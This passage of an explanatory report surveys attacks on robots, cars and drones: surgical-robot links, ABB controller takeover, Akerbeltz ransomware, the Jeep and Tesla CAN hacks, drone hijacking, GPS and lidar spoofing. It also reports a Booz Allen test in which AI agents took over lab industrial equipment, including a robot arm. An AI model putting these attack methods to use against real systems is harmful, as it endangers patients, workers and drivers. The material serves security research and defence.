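None of these experiments involved a patient. The Raven II was a research robot without approval for clinical use. According to the companion study, the da Vinci was the only system with US approval at the time, and it used a private network because the surgeon and the robot were in the same room. Althoefer told Naked Security that his operating theatre was isolated, and for a robot like the da Vinci, that was a fair answer to the attacks by Bonaci and colleagues.

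It does not fully answer Alemzadeh and colleagues, whose attack starts from the hospital's own network. They cite researchers at a hospital group who found that the firewalls protecting surgical robots could crash when scanned for flaws, leaving the robots open to intruders. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* (2026) lists hospital networks, software updates and internet connections during operations as weak points. A robot may therefore be reachable from outside even if the surgeon is sitting a few metres away.

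The use of students is a smaller problem. Bonaci and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained non-surgeons did about as well as surgeons on simple robotic tasks. But their figures probably overstate how much delay affects an experienced surgeon. In 2026 the University of Illinois Chicago reported that surgeons had operated safely with a delay of 378 milliseconds, including 300 that the researchers had added. A steady delay is presumably easier to get used to than one that changes with every packet, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

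### How surgeons protect remote operations now

Remote surgery has since moved from experiments to patients. Surgeons worldwide have performed more than 500 remote robotic operations, and China has approved a system for them, according to *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026). On 25 October 2026, a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a patient 56 km away, in the first remote robotic operation between two US hospitals. The US regulator had authorised it as part of a clinical study that also examines protection against cyberattacks, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Médico usa robô para operar paciente a 56 km de distância*.

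The best evidence that remote robotic surgery works comes from a Chinese trial, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 72 patients with prostate cancer or kidney tumours to remote or local robotic surgery, and nine withdrew. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The surgeons operating remotely were 1,000 to 2,800 km from their patients, and the average round-trip network delay was between 20 and 48 milliseconds. The trial tested the link's reliability but not its resistance to attack.

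These links are much better protected than the one in the Raven experiments. The Chinese hospitals used dedicated lines and kept a second console in the operating theatre so a local surgeon could take over. Folha de Pernambuco's *E se a internet falhar?* describes an August 2026 operation between Santiago in Chile and Goiânia in Brazil that used two independent fibre-optic connections, a 5G link in reserve and a dedicated VPN. Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away* reports that two local surgeons were ready to step in when a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Gibraltar in March 2026.

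Professional guidelines now include the main protections that Bonaci and colleagues recommended. The expert panel that Fong and colleagues report on voted unanimously for end-to-end encryption of all data, including video, which had seemed too difficult to encrypt in 2015. It also recommended, with 97% in favour, that the network authenticate the devices, people and locations for each operation. Wang, Buehler and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures*, set out technical guidelines from the robot industry, under which only authorised robot systems may connect to the surgical network. But these are recommendations, and Fong and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 operations met them.

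Japan's guidelines have required encrypted VPNs since 2022, but 5G connections remain exposed to jamming and denial of service, as *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* (2025) notes. The reserve connections and the surgeon at the patient's side therefore matter for security as well as for medical emergencies. Fong and colleagues recommend that a surgeon able to perform the procedure or control bleeding be on site for every remote operation, and in the room during the critical parts of high-risk ones.

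None of the complications listed from published studies was a cyberattack. That is reassuring, but a few hundred closely supervised operations are weak evidence of how often criminals would attack a routine service.

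## What can an attacker do to a factory robot?

Unlike a surgical robot, a factory robot usually repeats a stored program with nobody guiding it, so a small change in its movements can go unnoticed. In 2017, Quarta and colleagues took over an ABB robot through its network connection. They made it draw a crooked line and changed its display to show false information. They also prepared an attack meant to wreck the arm, but did not run it.

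### What a robot arm has to get right

The arm was an ABB IRB 140, driven by an IRC5 controller. The controller's main computer handles almost all communication with the outside world, so it is the most exposed part. Each time the controller starts, the teach pendant and the axis computer, which drives the motors, download their software from the main computer and run it without checking for a valid signature. Anyone who controls the main computer can therefore take over the other two.

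The board that handles emergency stops is better protected. Users cannot reprogram its circuits, and the pendant's emergency stop button is wired directly to the board.

Quarta and colleagues judged attacks by whether they broke one of three requirements. Accuracy means that the robot reads its sensors precisely and moves within an acceptable margin of error. Safety means that operators get correct information and can trigger emergency procedures that work quickly. Integrity means that the controller keeps a badly written program from damaging the robot itself. (The integrity of a message is a different matter.)

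### Five kinds of attack

| What the attacker changes | Possible result | How far the researchers went |
|---|---|---|
| Control settings | Inaccurate or unstable movement | Made the real arm draw a crooked line |
| Calibration data | Joints driven past their limits | Loaded false data but did not start the robot |
| Production program | Defective products | Loaded their own code, but described no sabotaged production run |
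| Displayed state | An operator who thinks a live robot is off | Changed the real pendant's display |
| Actual state | Movement when the operator expects none | Found evidence in the software of another ABB robot |

ABB keeps the control settings in files because one model of controller must drive many kinds of arm. The files describe the arm's dimensions, how strongly each motor corrects an error, the speed limits and how the brakes behave. An attacker who alters these files can spoil the robot's work without changing its program, so an engineer who checks the program will find nothing wrong.

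A robot's controller uses calibration data to correct its sensor readings. If the data is false, the controller misjudges the position of a joint and drives the joint to the wrong place. If an attacker changes the data while the arm is moving, a controller that monitors speed and position may detect the error and stop the arm. The attacker could then keep the robot out of action by repeating the change.

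Changing the production program is more direct. An attacker could move a weld or skip a step, but would leave evidence in the program's code.

The last two attacks mislead the operator about the robot's state. The attacker can change the display without changing the robot, or change the robot's actual mode without changing the display. Some safety functions also depended on radio links, such as the emergency stop button on a wireless pendant sold by COMAU. Someone who interfered with such a link could stop the robot repeatedly or prevent the operator from stopping it.

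### From a fixed password to full control

Quarta and colleagues started with access to the network but no valid password. The flaws they used were all ordinary, but together they gave the team complete control.

The controller had a built-in account for the service box, ABB's router for remote monitoring. The account's password was the same on every controller, and owners could not change it. The account could reach only a small part of the system, but that part accepted commands, including one that switched off the login system. The researchers could then add their own software to the files that the controller loads at startup, and restart it. They also found memory errors that let them in without the account.

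An attacker could have prepared much of an attack without buying a robot. ABB offered a free simulator that shared most of its code, and therefore most of its flaws, with the real controller. KUKA and COMAU gave their software only to customers, so an attacker would have needed brief access to a controller or a stolen memory card to get it.

ABB fixed or mitigated all the reported flaws and published an advisory before the paper appeared. Quarta and colleagues noted that some flaws were hard to remove without breaking the controller's startup process. They expected other manufacturers' robots to be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack because the designs are similar, but they did not claim that those robots had the same programming errors.

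### How one setting bent a straight line

For the accuracy attack, the researchers changed one number, the proportional gain, which determines how strongly the controller's closed loop reacts to an error in a joint's position. They halved the first joint's gain and told the robot to move in a straight line.

The tool strayed from its normal path by less than 2 mm. In *Rogue Robots*, a companion paper for a wider audience, Maggi, Quarta and colleagues describe the robot drawing the line on a tablet with a stylus. The normal and altered lines looked the same until the researchers magnified the recorded positions. They say an operator standing beside the robot would not have noticed any difference in its movement, though they did not test this on a group of operators.

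A simplified example shows why a lower gain has this effect. Suppose the controller uses nothing but proportional control, so that each axis moves at a speed equal to its gain times its position error. To keep moving, the axis must always be slightly behind its target:

lag = speed ÷ gain

At 50 mm per second, a gain of 50 per second gives a lag of 1 mm, and halving the gain doubles the lag to 2 mm.

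If all the axes lag equally, the tool still follows the right line, but slightly late. For example, a drawing machine might use two motors to move a pen diagonally, each at 50 mm per second. If both gains are 50, the pen is 1 mm behind in both directions and stays on the diagonal. If an attacker halves one gain, the pen is 2 mm behind in one direction and 1 mm behind in the other, so it is about 0.7 mm to the side of the line.

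In a real arm, the joints rotate and their speeds change as the tool moves along a straight line, so the error changes too and the tool's path bends. ABB's controller also accounts for how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing, which reduces the lag. The example therefore shows why the tool leaves the line, but not how far.

A 2 mm error would make no difference to a robot stacking boxes, but it could ruin a machined part or weaken a weld in a car body. Maggi and colleagues accept that quality control would normally catch such defects, which would reach customers only if every later check failed. Even if it caught the defects, the factory might have to throw away a large batch and would have trouble finding the cause.

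### Which attacks did the researchers carry out?

The researchers demonstrated both the crooked line and the false display. For the display, they altered the pendant's software to show the robot in manual mode with its motors off. The robot was actually in automatic mode with its motors on, ready to run any program an attacker loaded. The attack worked because the pendant did not check who had made its software.

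Quarta and colleagues only partly tested the destructive attack, which was meant to drive the joints past their physical limits so that the arm would collapse on itself. They created false calibration files and loaded them onto the controller, which accepted them. They did not start the robot, because they had no permission for experiments that might break it. They showed the files to a laboratory technician who normally operated the robot, and he confirmed that the effects would be destructive. They also examined the code that monitors speed and position, and concluded that an attacker could bypass its checks. Their prediction that the arm would destroy itself is well supported, but nobody has seen it happen.

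The evidence that an attacker can change the robot's actual mode is also indirect. Maggi and colleagues write that they carried out this attack, but the conference paper describes only signs in the software of ABB's YuMi cobot that it was possible. The researchers did not have a YuMi to test it on.

### ABB's reply

ABB objected to the claim that a false display could endanger workers. In a statement that Maggi and colleagues added to their paper on 18 May 2017, the company said the mode shown on the pendant is for information only and is not part of the safety system. Regulations require guarding around the robot's work area. If someone enters while the robot is in automatic mode, the guarding triggers a protective stop, whatever the pendant shows.

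The researchers answered that not every site follows the regulations. They cited their survey of robot users and said they had carried out their own attacks on an installation that did not comply.

ABB's reply is convincing for a properly guarded robot, because the stop does not depend on the software the researchers altered. The survey is weak evidence against ABB's reply. Many respondents had customised their safety measures, but customising can mean adding protection. Five of 17 found the default measures too limiting for some uses, but nobody asked whether their sites complied with the rules.

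The reply leaves two gaps. A cobot may have no guarded area, which makes a false or altered mode [more dangerous](#). Guarding also protects people but not products, so it would not have prevented the crooked line.

### How many robots and routers could strangers reach?

Maggi and colleagues list the makers of the 28 robots they had found online by late March 2017: nine from FANUC, nine from Yaskawa, five from ABB, four from Kawasaki and one from Mitsubishi. These are search results, and the true number of robots may be slightly lower. Quarta and colleagues mention only three distinct ABB controllers.

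Industrial routers were far more common. The researchers found 83,673 from 12 brands, and 5,105 of them (about 6%) required no authentication. The total included 6,219 routers from eWON, the brand ABB used for its service box, and 1,160 of those eWON routers had no authentication.

Most of these routers probably had nothing to do with robots, since factories, utilities and other businesses use them to connect all sorts of equipment. One brand, Sierra Wireless, accounted for 60% of the total. The researchers did not connect to the routers to see what was behind them, so the count shows that many industrial networks had a router visible from outside, but not how many robots an attacker could have reached through one.

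### Robot programs that accept any command

Even a controller without flaws can run an insecure program. Factory engineers write these programs in special languages that differ by manufacturer. Pogliani, in *OTRazor*, recalls that during the 2017 research the team learned how much these languages could do besides moving an arm. In ABB's app store, they found a web server written in one of these languages. The server had a flaw that let outsiders read files they should not have had access to, and ABB removed it after the team reported the problem.

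Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Insecure Code Patterns in Industrial Robot Programs*, examined the programming languages of eight large robot manufacturers. All eight let a program exchange data with other machines, so that, for example, a camera system can send the arm the location of a part to pick up. But the researchers knew of no library for these languages that provided strong encryption such as TLS, so programmers could not easily protect the connection.

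To find out how programmers used these functions, the researchers wrote a tool that follows data through a program. The tool reports any number that arrives from the network and is used in a movement command without being checked. They ran it on public programs for ABB and KUKA robots.

Of the 22 programs that received outside data in a way the tool could recognise, 16 used it unsafely. In most of these, anyone who could send data to the program could move the robot. The researchers found no program that checked its input properly, for instance by rejecting positions outside the work area. Some of the unsafe programs were adapters that connect industrial arms to ROS, so a factory robot connected through one may have the same weakness as a ROS 1 robot in a laboratory.

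The sample is small, and public code may be worse than the secret code companies use in their factories. But the tool also missed some risks, including a dangerous data path in the ROS adapter for ABB robots. It did not count 28 KUKA programs that used built-in functions for outside control, because the controller receives the data and the program never handles it.

Programmers also seem to rarely discuss security. On 11 popular automation forums, about 2.3% of roughly 470,000 pages contained words such as "security", "vulnerability" or "attack". One post offered code that took coordinates from the network and moved the robot to them without any checks.

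Some of the languages can also load new code while a program is running. Pogliani and colleagues used this to write a test program that downloads and runs further malicious code, and SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could build self-spreading malware. An attacker would first have to get such a program onto a robot, perhaps through a contractor who writes programs for several factories. Trend Micro (2020), the security company that worked with the Milan team, recommended treating robot programs as "powerful code" and checking all their input.

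### Holding a robot to ransom

A criminal may have little use for a crooked weld, but could lock a robot and demand money to release it. *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) describes Akerbeltz, demonstration ransomware for the UR3, a small collaborative robot from Universal Robots. It could infect the robot from a USB stick plugged into the pendant, or over the local network through known flaws.

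Once inside the robot, Akerbeltz had root access. It changed the password, disabled the default safety configuration and blocked the network connections the owner might have used to regain control. It then encrypted the robot's programs and displayed a message on the pendant. The researchers did not release the code.

They write that the attack makes the robot "totally useless". That may be too strong, because they did not test whether a factory could reinstall the software and restore its programs from a backup. They also claim to have found more than 300 new vulnerabilities in the robot, but the paper does not list them. All the authors worked for Alias Robotics, which was developing a security product for robots from this manufacturer.

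Maggi and colleagues imagined a subtler kind of extortion. An attacker could secretly add small defects to some of a factory's products, record which ones, and demand money for the list. Backups would not help, because the defective products would already be in the warehouse or with customers. They called this hypothetical and pointed out that criminals have quicker ways to make money.

The researchers say that Universal Robots did not formally answer their reports in 2019, and that when they confronted its representatives at a conference, they were told the robot "is designed to be open". The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) adds that flaws Cerrudo and Apa reported in 2017 still affected most of the company's robots in 2021. Mayoral-Vilches repeats the complaint about unanswered reports in his 2025 thesis, but he uses almost the same words as in 2019, so the repetition is not evidence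 of how the company behaves now.

Universal Robots handled the 2026 flaw in its cobots differently. It fixed the flaw and published an advisory in May that rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 and thanked Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who had found it. TechRadar reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), also lists no exploitation but warns that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control.

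Universal Robots says that its robots are not designed for direct access from the internet and that company firewalls usually prevent it. Firewalls help against strangers who scan the internet for robots, but not against someone who has already broken into an office computer on the same network. Quarta and colleagues expected many attackers to reach a controller this way.

### Are attackers targeting factory robots in 2026?

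Factories have about 5 million robots, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots*. Attackers regularly break into industrial companies, but they rarely reach the machinery. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations between April and June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Most involved phishing, ransomware or other familiar methods.

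In the clearest case of physical damage, an intruder at an Israeli food producer opened valves in a refrigeration system, which sent liquid carbon dioxide into the compressors and destroyed them. Sending the command to open a valve was easy, but knowing which valves to open and what that would do to the compressors was difficult.

Anyone who takes over a robot's controller can stop the arm, but making it stray 2 mm from a straight line requires knowledge of control engineering. Quarta's team included robotics specialists and still asked a technician to confirm what the false calibration data would do. The lack of subtle sabotage may be due more to a shortage of this knowledge than to the quality of the robots' security. Some sabotage may also have gone unnoticed, since factories may blame small defects on wear or poor maintenance.

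AI is making this knowledge easier to get. In October 2026 the American consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published a test in which two advanced AI models attacked an isolated laboratory factory with real industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. The operators told the models which network addresses to examine but gave them no code or engineering documents.

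InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes AI agents whose objectives included taking over a robot arm. One agent found the arm's programming interface, gained administrator rights, worked out its protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it. Finding and moving the arm took a few minutes. The agents needed human approval before exploiting a flaw or causing any physical effect.

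The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal commands, much as Quarta and colleagues used a fixed password and the controller's own command functions. The models' main advantage was speed, because they did in minutes what had previously taken several specialists days. The test did not include sabotage as subtle as the crooked line, and a real factory might have had staff watching for intruders.

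Conventional defences such as firewalls, separated networks and security software delayed the models or blocked some of their actions, though the models often found another route. In one run, they could not start a motor remotely because someone had set it to local control.

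## How were cars and drones taken over?

A car contains a network of computers. Between 2010 and 2017, researchers broke into the networks of several models, at first through a cable and later from anywhere in the country. They used the entertainment system to send false commands to the brakes and steering. Drones were often easier to take over, because they receive commands and position signals by radio and some had no way to check whether these were genuine.

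### Messages without a sender

The computers in a car are called electronic control units (ECUs), and each handles a job such as braking, steering or locking the doors. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 70 ECUs in a luxury car. The ECUs exchange messages over shared wires, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. This lets a car tighten the seat belts when it predicts a crash, or turn up the radio as it speeds up.

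Every unit on a bus receives every message. A message starts with a number that identifies its subject, such as the turn signal, followed by up to eight bytes of data. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, so if the radio sends a correctly formatted turn-signal message, the lights flash just as they would if the driver had moved the lever.

Many cars have several buses, often with the brakes and engine on one and the comfort functions on another. According to industry experts, carmakers often separate them for network capacity and ease of integration, though Checkoway's group had assumed the reason was security. A few ECUs connect to more than one bus, so an attacker who reprograms one of them can cross from one bus to another.

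### From a cable to a phone call

In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected their own equipment to a car's internal network. They changed the speedometer display, stopped the engine, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics objected that anyone who could get inside the car to do this could also cut the brake lines.

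Checkoway and colleagues, from the same two universities, accepted the criticism and looked for ways to break into a car from outside. They studied a mid-priced saloon, and the manufacturer had made between 100,000 and 200,000 of that model that year. Each route below gave them complete control of the car's systems.

| Way in | What the attacker has to do | What the driver or mechanic notices |
|---|---|---|
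| CD with a software update | Get the driver to insert it | A cryptic message on the display |
| Altered song on a CD | Get the driver to play it | A CD that seems faulty |
| Mechanics' diagnostic device | Join the garage's Wi-Fi network | Nothing |
| Bluetooth, through a phone | Put a malicious app on a phone already paired with the car | Nothing |
| Bluetooth, directly | Stay near the car and guess its PIN | Nothing |
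| Mobile phone network | Call the car and play a specially made sound | Nothing |

Checkoway and colleagues altered a song so that it played normally on a PC but sent messages over the car's internal network (CAN) when the car played it. Guessing the Bluetooth PIN took 15 minutes, 12.5 hours and 13.5 hours in three trials. The diagnostic device that mechanics plug into a port in the car could infect every car it was used on. They also wrote a program that spread from one such device to another without human help.

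Car owners sometimes plug in devices of their own, such as trackers. Ian Foster studied some of these devices and found that their security was often an afterthought (Foster and Koscher, 2015, *Exploring Controller Area Networks*).

The two university studies did not name the car or explain the attacks in enough detail for others to repeat them. Charlie Miller, later a security researcher at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of IOActive attacked a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius and published their methods, but they connected to the cars by cable. Toyota replied that it concentrated on preventing attacks from wireless devices outside the car and believed its systems were secure.

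### How the Jeep attack reached the steering and brakes

Miller and Valasek then compared the designs of many vehicles and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had many entry points for an attacker, a simple internal network and several features that let computers steer or brake. They could also afford it. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they took control of it remotely.

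The entertainment unit, Uconnect, connected to the mobile network of the American carrier Sprint. One of its internal services accepted connections from that network, and the researchers used it to run their own code on the unit's main chip. They could then find the car's location and control the radio, display and air conditioning.

The entertainment unit's main chip could not send CAN messages, because a second chip handled them. So the researchers used the main chip to replace the second chip's firmware with firmware that would send any message they chose. The unit was connected to both of the Jeep's buses, so these messages could reach every ECU that controlled something physical.

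An attacker needed access to Sprint's network but could be anywhere in the United States. The driver did not have to click on anything or make any mistake.

### Why speed limited some of the effects

ECUs constantly exchange ordinary messages. The researchers could work the turn signals and locks and change the engine speed shown on the dashboard by imitating these messages. Some of the more dangerous effects required diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests. Most ECUs ignore diagnostic messages when the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour (8 to 16 km/h).

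Below that speed, the researchers could disable the brakes with a function meant for bleeding air from the brake lines. They could also stop the engine with a test that shuts off a fuel injector.

Steering was harder. The Jeep could park itself, so its power steering accepted commands from a parking computer. But when false commands conflicted with real ones, the parking system switched itself off. The researchers got round this by silencing the parking computer with a diagnostic message, which worked only at low speed, and then sending commands in its place. Each steering command needed a valid checksum, and they found the method for calculating it in the parking computer's firmware.

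The Prius had been less well protected. When its brakes received real messages from the collision prevention system and false ones, they followed whichever came more often, much as a ROS 1 wheel driver would. The Jeep's response shows that engineers could limit an attack on the CAN bus without adding authentication.

The public mostly learned about the attack from a test drive described in Wired. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that Valasek and Miller cut the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch beside the highway. By their account, the brake attack worked only at low speed, so the test drive does not show that a hacker could disable the brakes at 70 miles per hour, though losing power in fast traffic is still dangerous.

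### The recall

Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, had known about the open service since October 2014. In May 2015 the researchers told the company that attackers could reach the service over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi. The company released a patch on 16 July, Wired published its article on 21 July, and a recall followed within three days.

The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles from model years 2013 to 2015, according to the *ODI Resume* (2015) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. They included Ram pickup trucks and Dodge and Chrysler cars with the same types of radio. NHTSA had received no reports of crashes or injuries caused by the flaw. Sprint blocked the open port the same week, which stopped long-distance attacks even on cars without the patch.

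Installing the patch took longer. Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to owners, who could also download the update or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by its October 2015 report and 98.6% by July 2017. These figures include vehicles that turned out not to need the update.

After the patch, the entertainment unit no longer accepted incoming connections. This closed the researchers' way in, but devices on the CAN bus still accepted correctly formatted messages without verifying who sent them.

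### Tesla's gateway and its checksum

In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, announced in *Car Hacking Research* that it had taken control of an unmodified Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. In a video described by Fortune (2016), the researchers applied the brakes of a moving car, turned on its wipers and opened its boot.

The attack on the Tesla began in the car's web browser, as Nie, Liu and Du explain in *Free-Fall*. Tesla offered a Wi-Fi network at its body shops and charging stations, and many cars had saved it and rejoined it automatically. An attacker near the car could set up a hotspot with the same name and send the browser to a malicious page. An attacker further away had to trick the driver into opening the page over the mobile network. According to CISA's *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, the browser had to be running in either case, so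 the attack depended more on circumstances than the one on the Jeep did.

The browser was old and had known flaws. The central display's operating system also had known flaws, and one that had been catalogued in 2013 gave the researchers root access. A separate computer, the gateway, controlled what passed between the display and the CAN buses. But its maintenance login had a fixed password stored in its firmware, and the gateway checked new firmware only with a checksum. The researchers calculated a matching checksum and installed their own firmware.

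They could then block messages as well as send them. Some ECUs prevent certain actions while the car is moving, but they get its speed from messages that the gateway passes on. By blocking these messages, the researchers could open the boot at high speed. At low speed, they used a diagnostic message to disable the stability control. The driver lost power assistance and had to brake and steer with more effort.

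Tesla sent out a fix over the internet within ten days of receiving the report. The fix restricted what an attacker could do from the browser and repaired the known operating system flaws. It also introduced code signing. The gateway would check the update program's signature, and that program would then check the new firmware for each ECU, so the small ECUs did not have to do the checking themselves.

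Keen Security Lab broke into Tesla's cars again the following year. *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reports that the lab found new flaws, bypassed the code signing and could again send any CAN message. Tesla distributed another fix that July, and according to its figures, most cars in use had installed it. The company said the risk was very low and it knew of no affected customers, according to Electrek.

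Code signing was still worth adding because it blocked the route that had worked in 2016. But signature-checking software can also have flaws, and an attacker who gets past it reaches the same network, where devices accept messages without verifying the sender.

### Were carmakers really faster?

Carmakers were slow to respond to the early research. Five years passed between Koscher's experiment and the Jeep recall, and Fiat Chrysler took nine months to patch a service it knew was exposed. ABB, by comparison, dealt with the flaws in its robot controller before the Milan researchers published their paper.

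Carmakers were better placed than many robot makers to fix machines they had already sold. Tesla could update a car without a garage visit, and an hour without a car does not cost its owner $20,000 a minute. Fiat Chrysler had no similar system for the vehicles it recalled, but it had dealers, owners' addresses and a recall process that required it to report its progress, all of which many robot makers lacked.

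Fiat Chrysler was also under pressure. It announced the recall at the government's urging, according to a USA Today report cited by Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*. It was already in trouble with the US Department of Transportation over 23 earlier recalls, covering more than 11 million vehicles. A regulator that could treat a software flaw as a safety defect gave the company a reason to act before anyone was hurt. (The rules for vehicles and robots come later.)

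Publicity probably mattered too, since far more people could imagine themselves in the Jeep than have stood next to an ABB robot arm. The two carmakers are a small sample, and both were responding to famous attacks on well-known brands, so their responses do not show how quickly the industry fixes flaws that never make the news.

Miller and Valasek returned to the subject in a keynote ten years later. According to USENIX's announcement, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*, the talk would cover what had changed and the industry's continuing difficulties with security.

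### Taking over a police drone for $40

Nils Rodday, a graduate student at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, borrowed a professional drone from its manufacturer on condition that he did not name it. Police and fire departments used the model, which cost €25,000 to €30,000.

The operator planned flights on a tablet, which sent commands over Wi-Fi to a small box. The box passed them to the drone over a longer-range radio link. The Wi-Fi used WEP, an outdated form of encryption that attackers can crack, but only from within about 100 metres. The radio link had no encryption and worked over several kilometres, as Rodday, Schmidt and Pras report in *Exploring Security Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

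To use that link, an attacker needed the address of the drone's radio chip. There were about 18 billion billion possible addresses, far too many to guess. But the chips replied to any message sent to the whole network, and their replies included their addresses. They also accepted remote changes to their settings, so Rodday could carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by making them send their traffic through his own radio. He worked out the commands by reverse-engineering the tablet's app, and could then start the engines, order a take-off or switch on the autopilot.

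The attack cost about $40, according to Rodday's *Hacking a Professional Drone*. He compared three ways of encrypting the link and concluded that only the radio chips' built-in encryption would stop outsiders from changing the chips' settings. Encryption in the app would hide the commands, but an attacker could still redirect them and, for example, discard them.

Rodday told the manufacturer, which planned to fix the problem in the drone's next version, according to Fierce Electronics' *Researcher Demonstrates Ease of Hacking a Police Drone*. That would not help police forces that already owned the drone. Rodday and colleagues said the company would have to patch every drone it had sold, and that other manufacturers used the same components.

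### Open Wi-Fi and open video

Cheap drones were even easier to take over. In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar released SkyJack, a drone that hijacked other drones. It was a Parrot AR.Drone 2, a popular model that cost about $200, with added equipment and software. SkyJack flew near another drone, found its Wi-Fi signal, disconnected the owner and posed as the owner, as Machine Design's *You knew this was coming* (2013) explains. SkyJack's pilot could then steer the stolen drone and watch through its camera.

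SkyJack needed no password because Parrot's drones neither encrypted the connection nor authenticated the pilot. Kamkar told Rash (2013) that it worked only on Parrot's drones and that owners could take steps to protect themselves. Twelve years later, in *Security Analysis of a Low-Cost Drone*, Reinkubjas (2025) examined a cheap Chinese quadcopter that still used unencrypted Wi-Fi, which made it possible to work out its commands. The flaw had clearly not disappeared from new products, though one drone is weak evidence about the whole market.

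An unencrypted link does not always let an attacker take control. In 2012, many American Predator and Reaper drones, which Morante and colleagues mention, did not fully encrypt their transmissions. Anyone who could receive and decode the video signal could see what the camera saw, and perhaps learn whom the aircraft was following. This was a serious failure of confidentiality for a military aircraft, but receiving the video did not let anyone steer, because video travels from the aircraft to the ground.

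### Moving a drone with false satellite signals

An attacker can also move a drone without sending it a command. On 19 June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team from the University of Texas at Austin did this at White Sands, New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Department officials had been sceptical, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012).

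A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small changes in timing greatly change the calculated position. Civilian GPS signals carried no proof of their origin, so an attacker could broadcast imitations and, once the receiver was following them, gradually change their timing, a technique called spoofing.

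Suppose a drone is hovering at 50 metres and false signals make its receiver report 60. The autopilot is supposed to hold the drone at 50 metres, so it lowers the drone by 10. The drone is now at 40 metres, but its receiver reports 50. If the attacker keeps raising the false altitude, the drone keeps descending. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Drone Hack* that, in the demonstration, false signals from half a mile away made the drone's receiver indicate that it was rising straight up, which forced the drone down.

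The team's device cost less than $1,000 to build, but building it took specialist knowledge. The team repeatedly overrode the drone's satellite signals, according to the University of Texas at Austin. The attacker had to be within radio range but did not need a password or a software flaw.

Six months before the test, Iran had captured a CIA surveillance drone nearly intact, which led to speculation about spoofing. The Texas experiment cannot show how Iran did it, because the test drone was a civilian model that relied on civilian GPS.

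A drone maker cannot add authentication to signals from satellites it does not operate, but its software can compare the position calculated from those signals with readings from other instruments. For example, a pressure sensor may show no climb when the satellite signals indicate one. The comparison helps only if the software gives the other instrument enough weight when the two disagree.

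## Can a machine be misled through its sensors or its AI model?

The false satellite signals that forced down the drone in New Mexico worked because a receiver measures whatever reaches its antenna. Other sensors have the same weakness. Attackers can shine a light into a camera, play sound at a gyroscope or imitate the echo that a car uses to measure distance. They can also alter an object in front of the sensor, so that the software misinterprets an accurate picture.

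### Attacks on the sensors

Three teams tested attacks on sensors in 2015 and 2016. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, attacked a driver-assistance camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Son, Shin and colleagues, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, attacked drones with sound. Yan, Xu and Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, worked mainly on a Tesla Model S but also tested their attack on the parking sensors of Audi, Volkswagen and Ford cars.

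| Sensor | What the attacker sends | Tested distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Imitation echoes | Indoors, with no range test | False walls 20 to 70 m away |
| Driver-assistance camera | Light from a laser or LEDs | 0.5 to 2 m | A blinded camera that missed the vehicle ahead |
| Tesla parking sensors | Loud ultrasound | Up to 10 m for the parking display, 1 m for self-parking | Undetected obstacles and collisions |
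| Tesla radar | Radio noise | 2 to 3 m | A detected object vanished from the dashboard |
| Drone gyroscope | Sound of one particular pitch | 10 cm | One drone crashed in 20 of 20 trials, another flew on |

### How to fake an echo

A lidar measures distance by sending out a pulse of laser light, timing its reflection and multiplying half that time by the speed of light. An echo after 0.2 millionths of a second means something is 30 m away. The lidar that Petit and colleagues tested did not mark its pulses, so it accepted any pulse of the right wavelength that arrived while it was waiting.

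The researchers used a 65-cent light detector and a $43 laser. When the detector picked up a pulse from the lidar, the laser sent one back after an adjustable delay. A longer delay made the false object appear farther away. The only real object was a wall at 1 m, but the lidar also reported copies of it at about 40, 50 and 70 m. Its tracking software classified them as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. The laboratory set-up included two pulse generators, but Petit told IEEE Spectrum that a small hobbyist computer could replace them.

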